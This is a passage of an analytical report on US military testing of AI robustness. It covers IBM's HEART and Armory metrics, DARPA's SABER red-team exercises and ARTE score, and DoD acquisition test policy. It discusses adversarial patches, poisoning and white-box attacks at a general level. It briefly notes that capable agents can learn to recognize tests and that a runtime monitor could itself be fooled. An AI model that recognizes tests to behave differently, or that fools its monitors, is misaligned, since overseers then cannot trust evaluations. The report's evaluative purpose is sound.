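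HEART's documentation recommends the differences in the last two rows as signs of how robust a model is. The one in the last row is unreliable because it subtracts a percentage of one group of images from a percentage of another. The attack made half of Model B's correct answers wrong, yet the difference is zero. If 80 of the originally correct answers had stayed correct, the difference would have been −30 points, as though the attack had helped.

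Clean minus robust accuracy is a sound measure of the damage from an attack, but it can mislead testers choosing between models. Model B lost fewer points mainly because its clean accuracy was lower, and Model A was still slightly more accurate under attack. Reporting clean and robust accuracy side by side is safer.

For object detectors, the tester follows the same steps with mAP in place of accuracy. HEART can also count specific failures, such as objects that disappear from the detector's output or false detections. Its documentation describes mAP as the difference between the predicted boxes and the true ones, even though a higher mAP means better predictions. This could confuse the newcomers for whom IBM designed the library.

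The documentation advises testers to measure how performance varies with the effort of the attack, such as the size of the change to the input or the number of queries. To do this, the tester repeats steps 3 and 4 with several limits on that effort and plots the results.

In GARD, DARPA wanted to know how much a new defense helped, while a tester using HEART's basic procedure wants to know how badly an attack hurts a particular model. HEART's approach better suits a military office with a finished model to examine, but the procedure doesn't define a score at which a model is too weak to use.

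### Maintenance and money

Two Six promised the other JATIC teams a new version of Armory every quarter and at first released them more often. piwheels' *armory-library* lists 12 releases between August 2023 and June 26, 2024, when version 24.6.1 came out. DepScope's *armory-library* still listed that version as the latest in April 2026, so seven full quarters had passed without a release.

Work on the code continued for at least another year. Three people made 73 changes in the 12 months to July 2025, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last change it recorded to July 14, 2025. The published package included none of the changes made since June 2024. Few people seem to have installed it. PyPI recorded 61 downloads of armory-library in one month of 2025, though this excludes users who got the code from JATIC's own server.

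IBM continued to update HEART, whose package page lists version 0.5.0. The three releases before that mostly added support for a newer version of Python, simplified the code for object detectors and addressed security weaknesses in other software HEART uses. HEART depends on ART for its attacks, so the slowdown in ART's development could affect it too.

Little public information is available about JATIC's funding. In the program's second phase, Kitware received $2.2 million for one year of work to maintain and develop its two toolkits, under an agreement through Tradewind, the Pentagon's arrangement for buying AI quickly. Neither toolkit came from GARD, and the acknowledgments in armory-library and HEART list contract numbers but no amounts. The Kitware award gives a rough idea of the cost of a year's work on two of JATIC's tools, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of the whole program.

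### From the CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office

On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg placed the office that took over GARD's tools under the department's head of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) quotes his memo, which tied the move to a White House plan to speed up the military's use of AI. A defense official told MeriTalk that the office would continue to carry out all its legally assigned duties.

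In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley, a former Air Force officer who had been working in industry, to lead the office. He gave Stanley's team 30 days to define measures of how fast the department deployed AI. Hegseth also said the department would now treat "barriers" in several activities, including testing and evaluation, as operational risks. According to the War Department, the administration's current name for the Defense Department, a new team could waive any such requirement not set by law.

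This policy could increase or reduce the use of JATIC's tools. The program exists partly to make testing faster, so an office under pressure to deploy a model might use them instead of building its own. But if the new team waives the test, the office does not need the tools.

On November 13, 2026, the department announced that the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. In its official release, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the department promised that existing programs and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The change followed a September executive order in which President Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*,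 so the new name by itself should not affect agreements for JATIC's tools.

The release mentions two of the office's programs, the Maven Smart System for command and intelligence and the War Data Platform, but not JATIC. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office had also removed most details about its staff and structure from its website. By late November the leadership page listed only Stanley and his deputy, and Pentagon spokespeople would not describe how the office was now organized.

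## DARPA's SABER program and field tests of battlefield AI, 2025–2026

While the Pentagon's AI office was adapting GARD's software to test models, DARPA started a program to test the vehicles and drones that carry them. It invited applications in a solicitation dated March 12, 2025, titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In SABER's field exercises, a red team plays the enemy and tries to make working machines fail. GARD had excluded military systems and tested models in software, on civilian data.

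### What laboratory tests leave out

DARPA argued that earlier research probably overstated what an attacker could do in battle. Researchers usually assumed the attacker had the model's weights and full control of its input, without asking how an enemy would get either. They also tended to attack single images, whereas light, weather, distance and angle keep changing for a camera in the field. On the SABER web page, DARPA describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because nobody had demonstrated attacks on it in operational settings.

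Laboratory tests can also overestimate robustness when the attack is weak, as DeepSec's did. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether a test has overestimated or underestimated robustness.

Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, managed the program. In his slides for applicants, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), he wrote that the military lacked adequate tools for AI red teams, procedures for using them, test ranges, and guidelines for certifying the teams. He apparently illustrated the lack of tools with a picture from the documentation of ART, the attack library that GARD had helped build, which can attack a model but can't deliver the attack to a moving vehicle.

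### From a detector's score to a vehicle's behavior

Suppose a self-driving vehicle passes a printed adversarial patch. Its camera takes 30 pictures a second. A detector finds objects in each picture, a tracker links them from one picture to the next, and a planner decides where to drive and how fast. A testbed such as Armory usually scores the detector on separate images.

In MITRE's APRICOT study, printing small adversarial patches roughly halved how often they produced a false object, to 41% of cases.

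The tracker changes the probability again. Suppose it ignores any object that does not appear in three pictures in a row. If the patch has a 41% chance of working in each picture, independently of the others, the chance that it works in three given pictures is 0.41³, or about 7%. Over one second, it has 28 chances to start such a run, and the probability of at least one is about 75%. Real pictures are not independent, because a patch that works from one angle will probably still work a thirtieth of a second later. If the patch worked either in every picture or in none, the probability would be 41%. The same detector score can therefore lead to very different results for the vehicle, depending on how long the patch stays in view and how the tracker handles it.

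An attack can also harm some parts of a system more than others. In GARD's tracking tests, a patch reduced the system's ability to detect people far more than its ability to link them between frames.

The effect on driving depends on the planner. A false object beside the road may not matter, while one in the vehicle's path could make it stop. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, might show that the path is clear, but this helps only if the software compares the sensors. In GARD's simulated street scenes, adding depth data barely reduced the damage from the strongest patch attack. An operator might notice the false object and override the vehicle, or trust the vehicle and let it stop.

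A system can also fail even if its model passes every test. Bastian told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that people had focused too much on the model. An enemy might instead interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the links between components. A testbed that passes stored images straight to a model cannot find those weaknesses.

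### The red team and the limits on its work

SABER has three technical teams. Contractors develop attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single toolkit. Existing research teams supply the vehicles and drones and act as the blue team, the side under attack. A government team, which may include national laboratories and federally funded research centers, plans the exercises, uses the contractors' tools and measures the damage. The contractors and the government team together form the red team.

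GARD kept the developers of defenses away from the testbed to avoid conflicts of interest. SABER divides the work less strictly, because the government team both carries out the attacks and measures how well they work. That team has no product to sell, but it has an interest in showing that its attacks improved.

DARPA restricted the attacks to those that act through the AI. For example, the red team may use hacking or electronic warfare to corrupt the AI's inputs, but may not take over a vehicle's steering directly. This rule isolates the risk that AI adds, but the exercises will not measure a vehicle's total vulnerability, since an enemy could also use the excluded methods.

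The solicitation ruled out giving the red team passwords or model weights before an attack. Later that month, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) described planned experiments with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. If the rest of the test stays the same, comparing these levels would show how much an attacker gains from knowing the system. DARPA also planned to vary how noticeable the attacks were and to test the effects of tampering with retraining data.

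DARPA excluded generative AI from SABER and concentrated on models that interpret sensor data. The red team will tell the blue team what it found, but SABER does not fund work on defenses. Bastian wanted the program to eventually lead to a software agent that takes information about a system and recommends which tests to run on it.

### Two exercises and eight experiments

DARPA planned SABER as a single 24-month phase, half the length of GARD. It told applicants to expect a start in early November 2025, but the first contracts began on February 1, 2026. If February was the program's first month, the schedule is:

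| Stage | Program months | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | February to May 2026 |
| Exercise with a ground vehicle | 5–13 | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Exercise with rotary-wing drones | 14–22 | March to November 2027 |
| Final work | 23–24 | December 2027 to January 2028 |

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. On this schedule, the first three would fall in June, August and November 2026. The red team starts with existing tools to set a baseline, then uses the contractors' new ones. DARPA told applicants to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York.

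The ground vehicle must cross terrain to reach a goal. It will probably carry optical and thermal cameras, GPS, lidar and radar, and the red team's main aim is to reduce its average speed. The drones will probably have only optical and thermal cameras. They fly reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to reduce the share of missions they complete.

Average speed is easy to measure, but it can miss a dangerous failure. If an attack hides an obstacle, the vehicle may keep going at full speed until it hits something, and its average speed would not reveal the attack before the crash. Bastian's slides mention vehicle safety among the things an attack could affect, so the evaluators may also record collisions.

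The design also makes it hard to tell why the red team improves. Bastian hypothesized that a team with the new tools can assess a system better than a team without them. But the baseline comes from the same team several months earlier, and by the ninth month that team will have had three weeks of practice on the same vehicle. A separate team with the same practice but only the old tools would show how much the new tools contributed.

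Bastian expected the procedures to apply to other battlefield systems because the two machines differ in viewpoint, movement and sensors. Two kinds of machine are a small sample for that conclusion, although they cover more real conditions than stored images do.

### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA's main measure of success is AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

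P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The three weights, θ, add up to 1, and DARPA may change them between exercises. A red team scores higher when its attacks do more damage, take less time or cost less. DARPA wants ARTE to exceed the baseline by 10% in the third month of each exercise, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

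For example, suppose the evaluators weight P at 0.5 and the other two at 0.25 each, and the vehicle averages 20 km/h without an attack and 16 km/h with one. P is then 0.80. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| Same damage, but faster and cheaper | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.87 |
| More damage for the same time and cost | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.87 |
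| No attack | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The second and third rows both meet the 40% goal, although the vehicle slows to 16 km/h in one and 7.4 km/h in the other. A commander would want to know which happened, so the evaluators need to report P, T and C separately. DARPA intended the measure to reveal trade-offs, not to pick a single best attack.

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. A red team that does nothing scores better than both successful attacks because it spends no time or money. The evaluators could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of damage. They could also account for it when setting the scales for time and cost, a step DARPA deferred until after the baseline experiment.

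Bastian's slides present 1/ARTE as a stand-in for the system's security risk, but 1/ARTE falls as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper, so a low value means a high risk. For the drones, the slides also appear to define P as the mission failure rate under attack divided by the success rate without one. If drones normally complete 90% of their missions and an attack cuts this to 45%, P would be 55/90, or 0.61. A stronger attack that cut it to 10% would raise P to 1.0 and lower the red team's score. The solicitation avoids this problem by dividing the success rate under attack by the success rate without one, which gives 0.50 and 0.11.

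A team could also meet or miss DARPA's early improvement goals by chance. A 10% rise in ARTE requires only a 9% fall in the weighted sum. If a week allowed 20 drone missions and half succeeded, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 30% to 70%.

ARTE measures the red team's progress, much as GARD's DFOM and DIBD measured progress in defenses. It doesn't define how much damage would make a vehicle unfit for use.

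### Contracts and results

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a contract of about $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists another worth up to $4.7 million. Both run from February 1, 2026, to January 31, 2028. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) leaves the winner of the larger contract blank.

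On May 4, 2026, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to lead the development of physical-world attack techniques and take part in the field tests. Its team includes Scientific Systems Company, a specialist in autonomous systems. Kitware also supplies two of the tools in JATIC, the Pentagon program that tests models in isolation. The three SABER contracts total about $12.6 million, and DARPA may have awarded others.

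DARPA's rules for SABER exclude defensive work, so any protection would have to come later, from people who use the findings. Some of the publicity still makes the program sound defensive. The headline on the BAE award refers to helping "defend" military AI, and Kitware's announcement mentions techniques to protect against attacks.

Kitware announced its contract about a month before the first exercise was due to begin, and the announcement contains no test results. Outsiders may see few results even after the exercises finish, because participants in the experiments need at least a Secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. DARPA had expected to place no such restrictions on GARD.

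DARPA plans to share what it learns with other parts of the military. Its intended partners include the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), U.S. Cyber Command and an Army office that provides simulated threats. Bastian hoped the program would affect how the department buys, tests and maintains systems with AI, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

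### What the AI Forge report found missing

SABER covers two kinds of machine and does not settle how to measure robustness in general. That question appears in DARPA's *AI Forge*, a June 2026 guide for university teams that want to join a research program run by DARPA, the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The guide draws on a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies.

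The guide calls for replacing "ad-hoc evaluations" with a common framework whose results officials could use to certify a system. It calls on researchers to develop formal taxonomies of what attackers do, uniform metrics for performance under adaptive attack, benchmarks with realistic threat models, and testbeds that turn a red team's findings into standard, repeatable tests. DARPA had asked for better metrics and realistic scenarios when it announced GARD in 2019, and seven years of work had not fully met those needs.

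Uniform metrics for adaptive attacks may be the hardest of these to produce. Two defenses never face quite the same adaptive attack, so a higher score may mean that a defense is more robust or that its testers tried less hard. Recording the time and money spent on each attack, as SABER plans to do, would help readers judge the testers' effort but not their skill.

DARPA and its partners see a similar problem with AI agents. According to the guide, results from today's fixed benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents perform in real use, partly because a capable agent can learn to recognize a test. The guide recommends tests that disrupt the agent's surroundings while it works, and methods for estimating the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, which an average score can hide in both agents and vehicles.

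A testbed that reproduces a red team's findings would connect field exercises with software such as Armory and Dioptra. If a patch stopped working in glare or beyond a certain distance, researchers could record images under those conditions and let other laboratories test their detectors on them. The test would leave out the vehicle's tracker, planner and operator unless the researchers simulated those too. They would also need access to the findings, and some of SABER's will probably be secret.

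## Use of the tools in acquisition testing, up to December 2026

The military bases its purchasing decisions on acquisition testing, which has its own organizations and rules, and not on the results of research programs such as GARD and SABER. A tool such as ART can affect a purchase only if a tester runs it on the product and an official with authority over the purchase acts on the score.

### From the contractor's tests to full production

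The contractor tests a product while building it. Government teams run developmental tests to show the program manager, who is in charge of the purchase, how the design is progressing and whether the product meets the contract. An operational test agency then has military users try the system under realistic conditions. Live-fire tests examine whether a system would survive an enemy attack and whether its weapons do enough damage.

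Testers supply evidence to the milestone decision authority, the senior acquisition official who decides whether a program goes ahead. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the main decisions for a large program.

| Decision | What the official approves | Evidence from testing |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Work to mature the technology | A test strategy and early evidence of feasibility |
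| Milestone B | Detailed design and development | Evidence that the program has reduced its main risks |
| Milestone C | Limited production | Developmental test results and an early operational assessment |
| Full-rate production | Production in quantity | Operational test results |

Urgent purchases, rapid prototypes and software can follow other routes, some of which lead directly to fielding. The department's research and engineering office approves the developmental test plans of the largest programs it oversees. DOT&E, the operational testing office, reviews the operational and live-fire plans of programs on its own oversight list.

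Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, they check that the test plans cover realistic conditions, "including possible adversarial action". That phrase could mean jamming or gunfire as well as adversarial examples, so it does not clearly require testers to attack the model.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, says the office wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The office plans to use data from all three in its own evaluations. A contractor's robustness test could then count as evidence much later in the program, even if the contractor chose a weak attack.

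### Four kinds of evidence

A claim that the military "uses" a testing tool can rest on very different evidence.

| Level | What would count as evidence | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A test office can obtain ART | Whether anyone there has run it |
| Use | A test center attacks a detector with HEART and records the score | Whether the score affected a decision |
| Policy or test plan | A manual requires evasion tests | Which attacks to run, and whether programs comply |
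| Contract | The buyer refuses delivery if the model scores too low under attack | Whether the attack was strong enough |

Evidence at one level does not imply evidence at another. A test center can try a tool that no policy mentions, and a program can ignore a policy or get an exception from it. A robustness score is binding on a purchase only if the contract includes it in an acceptance criterion, a measured result that the product must reach before the buyer takes delivery.

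### Availability: tools that military testers can get

A DARPA project page on DOT&E's website listed Armory, ART and GARD's other public tools in May 2022, years before the CDAO took them over. The page described them as available to "the research community" and encouraged interested researchers to use them. DOT&E oversees operational testing, so its staff and the testers who read its website could easily have learned of the tools. The page does not report any test of a military system.

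HEART, IBM's selection of ART attacks for defense users, is aimed more directly at testers. IBM, as the developer, describes HEART in its documentation as "operation-ready" and suited to real defense uses. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page for the defense and aerospace testing workshop DATAWorks, gives drones and surveillance as examples of those uses.

IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* follows a tester named Amelia, who is worried about attacks on defense models and finds HEART through JATIC's website. Amelia is apparently fictional, so the tutorial shows how IBM expects people to use HEART and is not a case study.

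Dioptra, which NIST offers to buyers among others, is at the same level.

### Use: who has run the tools on what

The best-documented government use of these tools is in GARD's own evaluations, and no purchase depended on those evaluations. NIST has mentioned feedback from Dioptra's users but has not named them.

Two military programs, Maven and the Army's Project Linchpin, would be natural users of these tools. Maven applies computer vision to drone and satellite images, and Linchpin aims to supply AI models to many Army systems. Detecting objects in aerial images is close to what GARD tested with xView, and MAITE, JATIC's shared interface, supports object detection. These similarities make it plausible that the programs used the tools, but do not establish that they did.

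The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is connected with JATIC through Kitware's NRTK, which simulates sensor effects rather than attacks. A detector that works on blurred images may still fail against an adversarial patch, so this connection is not evidence that the agency tests its models against attacks.

To show that a tool was used in acquisition, a public record would have to name the system or type of system, who tested it, the tool and version, and the decision the test informed. It would not need to include the score. A program office could publish that much without telling an enemy how to defeat the system.

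### Policy: what the 2024 manual requires

The strongest requirement for adversarial testing is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E wrote for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual implements *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), which sets the general policy for both kinds of test. Both documents took effect on December 9, 2024.

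The manual requires live-fire testing of these systems to include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Testers must also consider how an enemy could attack the data, the model and the sensors. DOT&E can approve exceptions for systems on its oversight list.

The wording is weaker for tests of the model by itself, which "may" include its performance under adversarial attack. A program's test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the program will derive others to suit its mission. The named metrics do not include accuracy under attack. A program could therefore report high accuracy on ordinary images early and not test for evasion until the live-fire tests, when changing the model costs more.

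The manual also uses "extraction" differently from ART, where it means stealing a model. The manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information or features from data with AI techniques, which is a normal use of AI, not an attack. The 2025 guidebook describes adversaries who query a system to reverse-engineer sensitive information, which is closer to the usual meaning. A team following the manual and a team following the guidebook could therefore run different tests under the same name.

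The manual does not mention ART, HEART, Armory or Dioptra, although DARPA had announced the transfer of GARD's tools to the CDAO nine months earlier. It does refer readers to the CDAO's toolkit for responsible AI, so the omission does not reflect a general objection to naming the office's products. The manual also directs the CDAO to work with the testing offices on "common tools and infrastructure". JATIC could enter operational testing through that work, but nobody is required to use it.

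No single available tool fully meets the live-fire requirement. ART has attacks for evasion, poisoning and extraction. Armory-library specializes in evasion, so a team that relied on it would need another tool to test for poisoning. A poisoning test also requires the training data and a way to retrain the model, which a contractor may not have handed over. Interfering with a real sensor, the kind of attack SABER is studying, takes equipment that no Python library provides.

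The manual sets no passing score. Developers may have to retrain a model until it reaches its "required performance metrics", but each program defines those metrics in its own requirements. A universal passing score would make little sense, because a patch that hides a truck from a surveillance drone does a different amount of harm from one that makes a weapon misidentify a target. But without any passing score, a program can do poorly on the required evasion tests and still go ahead.

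Some other rules in the manual would make a robustness test more credible. Operational testers must keep an independent dataset that shares no item with the developer's data and that the developer never sees, so a contractor cannot train the model on the test images. For a white-box test, the testers would still have to attack the finished model directly.

### Policy: what the 2025 guidebook and the CDAO recommend

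The developmental testing office published its guidebook in February 2025. It is advisory, but it explains more clearly than the manual why testers should attack a model.

Military testers often use design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a limited set of test conditions that gives the most information. If a detector recognizes 95% of vehicles at 100 meters and 85% at 300 meters, they might estimate about 90% at 200 meters. This works if performance changes smoothly, but a machine-learning model can fail sharply after a tiny change to its input. The experiment can therefore miss a damaging patch or pattern that lies between the tested conditions, and make the model look more predictable than it is.

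The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore recommends separate tests of average and worst-case performance. Design of experiments can still measure the average. For the worst case, testers should use red-teaming in which each result guides the next attempt, much as in PGD.

DOT&E's annual report also supports design of experiments, because the method gets the most information from scarce test resources. This is compatible with searching for worst-case failures if a program pays for both kinds of test. If money runs short, the search will probably be easier to cut than the familiar statistical design.

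The guidebook also summarizes the CDAO's own testing frameworks, which are guidance too. They include adversarial testing as a way to test a model. For the complete system, the CDAO recommends using a threat model to identify how the system could fail, then writing test cases for those failures. This would help testers avoid averaging over attacks without considering which ones matter, as DeepSec did. According to the guidebook, building threat models and keeping them current usually takes considerable expertise and money.

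According to the guidebook's account of the CDAO framework, testers should "create adversarial examples and use other robustness training techniques". This mixes testing with development, since training on adversarial examples changes the model. If testers give their examples to the developer for training, they need new attacks for the final test, because reusing the old ones would mainly test whether the model resists attacks it has already seen.

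The table compares the three sets of guidance.

| Document | Binding | Adversarial testing | Tools | Passing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 manual | Yes, with possible exceptions | Required in live-fire tests, optional for the model alone | Names none of the four | Left to each program |
| 2025 guidebook | No | Recommended for finding worst-case failures | Sends readers to JATIC's website for guidance on automated tools | Advises testers to help set minimum levels that suit the mission |
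| CDAO frameworks | No | Recommended | Published on JATIC's website | Advises testers and users to set levels that trigger action after fielding |

The guidebook's reference to JATIC's website is the closest link between this policy and GARD's software. A tester who looks up the CDAO's frameworks there has a good chance of also finding HEART and armory-library. The guidebook describes automated tools as helpful but does not require their use for a program's approval.

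According to the manual, the CDAO leads the department's strategies, guidance and policy on AI assurance under Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. The manual uses that authority to require the office to publish methods and best practices, but not to require any particular attack, tool or score.

The Department of Defense (2025) completed a companion to its AI guidebook, covering autonomous systems, in September 2025. The AI guidebook had left the cyber risks specific to AI to a later document on cyber testing, and in March 2026 the department issued a new manual on cyber developmental testing (Jamison, 2026). Cyber testing cannot replace tests of the model's inputs, because an attacker can put a printed patch on a truck without breaking into a computer.

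DOT&E announced in its annual report that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The overhaul could make the 2024 requirement for adversarial live-fire tests more specific or remove it.

### Contracts: what an acceptance criterion would need

A policy that requires an evasion test creates work for the tester, but an acceptance criterion would also affect the contractor, who could lose payment or have to fix the model if it failed. For a detector, the contract might require a minimum mAP under a named patch attack, on images the government holds, with a limit on the patch's size. It would also need a minimum score without an attack, because a contractor could otherwise meet the robustness requirement with a defense that makes the detector much worse in normal use.

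The guidebook illustrates a similar problem with a hypothetical chemical detector. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, the contractor will tend to build a detector that raises many false alarms, perhaps so many that troops cannot use it. Rewarding any single score, including accuracy under adversarial attack, can distort a design in this way.

The number of test images also affects who bears the risk of a wrong result. The table shows how often chance alone would produce the wrong decision if a contract required a classifier to label at least 60% of images correctly under attack.

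| Classifier's true accuracy under attack | Correct decision | Wrong decision with 100 images | Wrong decision with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Reject | About 18% | Less than 0.1% |
| 65% | Accept | About 12% | Less than 0.1% |

With 100 images, the buyer would accept the weaker classifier almost one time in five. These figures assume independent images and the same attack throughout. A larger sample cannot correct for a weak attack, so the contract would also have to say who chooses the attack and whether the government can adapt it to the contractor's defense. A contractor would want a fixed attack because it makes the requirement easier to predict, but the contractor could then tailor the defense to that attack, and GARD was meant to get beyond defenses of that kind.

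It may be better to set the requirement for the whole system than for the model alone. The guidebook describes "runtime assurance", in which a monitor switches to a simpler, more dependable model when the main one appears unreliable. If an attack fools the main model 60% of the time and the monitor catches 80% of those errors, the attack succeeds 12% of the time, provided the backup model then answers correctly. Under a contract that required testing only the main model, the buyer might reject a system that works. An enemy who knew about the monitor could try to fool it too, so the 12% would hold only until someone designed such an attack.

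The manual and the guidebook both cover contracts, mainly to secure what testers need. The manual directs test organizations to help program managers obtain the contractor's training data, model architecture, trained parameters and training methods. A government team could use these to run white-box attacks and poisoning tests. The guidebook warns against setting evaluation criteria too early, because developers may need to train several models before they know which design works. A program could therefore buy access to the models first and add a required score later, but the government may have less power to negotiate by then.

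### Contracts: two requests for testing systems in 2026

In February 2026, the Defense Intelligence Agency asked companies how it should build a capability for testing AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) was open for a week. A request for information collects ideas and does not buy anything, so the agency showed interest in testing without committing to a tool or a robustness requirement.

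A larger request followed on March 11, when the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for an "evaluation harness", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The project is called MYSTIC DEPOT, and companies had until March 24 to respond.

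A harness connects a model to a set of tests, runs them and reports the scores. MYSTIC DEPOT would do this for models from any vendor, on unclassified and classified networks, including computers with no outside connection. It would test new models as they appear, simulate poor communications, and compare how well people and AI systems perform separately and together. The request calls for the product to include automated red-teaming with "adversarial prompts and attack patterns".

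The companies would also develop benchmarks, including a way to keep vendors from gaming them. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, reported that the results should establish what counts as a good score, which the 2024 manual leaves to each program, and be easy for decision makers to act on. The officials also wanted the system not to systematically favor any vendor or type of model. Differences in access can make this difficult, because a white-box attack on a model whose weights the government has is much stronger than a black-box attack on one it can only query.

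Several of these aims resemble those of Armory and Dioptra: repeatable tests, interchangeable models and a common way to report results. DefenseScoop's report mentions none of the four tools, though a winning company could still use ART in its harness because ART is open source. The request is for a testing system, not for a model that has to pass one. At the contract level, it is only a sign that requirements for models to pass such tests may follow.

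### Little use, or use that nobody publishes

These documents show that tools are available and that policy calls for adversarial tests, but not that a test organization used GARD's tools on a product the military was buying or that a contract made delivery depend on a robustness score. One explanation is that acquisition programs have made little use of the tools.

Some evidence supports this. Armory-library has had few downloads from PyPI, and its releases have stalled. In 2026, two intelligence organizations and the Defense Innovation Unit were still looking for ways to test AI. The Department of Defense's developmental testing office describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" in an undated web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous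 AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardized, enforceable benchmarks for AI safety. Without an agreed standard, testers have less reason to adopt any particular tool.

The other explanation is that testers use the tools without publishing the results. PyPI doesn't count downloads from JATIC's own server. A report that a certain patch defeats a certain drone would help an enemy, so a program would probably classify it. The 2024 manual also covers special access programs, which have stricter secrecy rules than ordinary classified work.

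Even the requirements may be secret. The guidebook warns that a public request for proposals can reveal weaknesses in the military's AI, and suggests that acquisition teams publish only general requirements and put sensitive ones in classified documents. A robustness threshold could reasonably be classified, because an enemy could use it to estimate how often an attack might succeed. The full requirements may therefore include a threshold even if the public contract does not.

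Secrecy is a better explanation for the missing scores than for the missing tool names. ART is public, so a policy that recommended it would reveal almost nothing about a particular weapon. The manual may leave out ART's name because naming it would favor a product that could soon become outdated, which is a common reason to keep software names out of policy.

Some unpublished trial use seems likely, since the CDAO paid companies to prepare these tools for testers and gave government staff access to them. The evidence for routine use in purchase decisions is much weaker. A declassified test plan or a contract clause could change that judgment, but more downloads would not, because they don't show what anyone tested.

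### Staff, time and money

Military testers and their advisers describe several obstacles to adversarial testing, even for programs that want it. According to the guidebook's summary, the CDAO's framework for operational testing notes that many programs lack the time, money or personnel. AI makes this worse because a model can change often, and each new version may need another test. A program that retrains its detector every month would need 12 rounds of attacks a year to test every version, and a defense added in one version could require a new adaptive attack.

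DOT&E's annual report says that testing complex systems requires "deep and broad" expertise. It calls for more advanced training of government staff and large, sustained investment in test infrastructure, including ways to imitate enemy systems that use AI. Automated tools can reduce the labor of running known attacks, but they help less with deciding which attacks are realistic or noticing that an attack has failed for technical reasons.

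In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argued that the Pentagon was weakening its own oversight. She pointed to its recent decision to halve DOT&E's size. She also said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the schedules she saw for four of the CDAO's contracts for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Khlaaf is not a military tester, but her point about time is consistent with the CDAO's own account of scarce resources.

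### Access to vendors' models

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) gives the separation between developers and government testers as one reason many research methods are inadequate for acquisition programs. University researchers who attack a model often have its code, weights and training data, but in a military purchase the contractor may hold all of these.

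The guidebook traces part of the problem to contract language. Standard clauses on "data" may not cover training data, and those on "software" may not cover the trained model. A program manager could buy a system with the usual rights and discover later that the test team has no right to inspect the model's weights. Federal purchasing rules are also often based on the assumption that the government will not pay for data. More flexible agreements allow access to be negotiated, but the program manager has to ask for it early and accept the cost.

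Without the model's weights, testers have only black-box and transfer attacks. A contractor can make a black-box test slower and weaker by limiting queries or returning only labels. If the contractor runs the white-box test and reports the score, the government cannot check it, and the contractor has the most to lose from a bad result.

The software that tests a model may also need approval before it can run. The guidebook notes that several tools can automate adversarial testing, but that they all assume the program has an accredited simulation, meaning one officially found to be good enough for a particular purpose. A program without one would have to build and accredit it first, and a simulation accredited for ordinary testing may need to be accredited again before testers use it for AI.

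### The shift to language models

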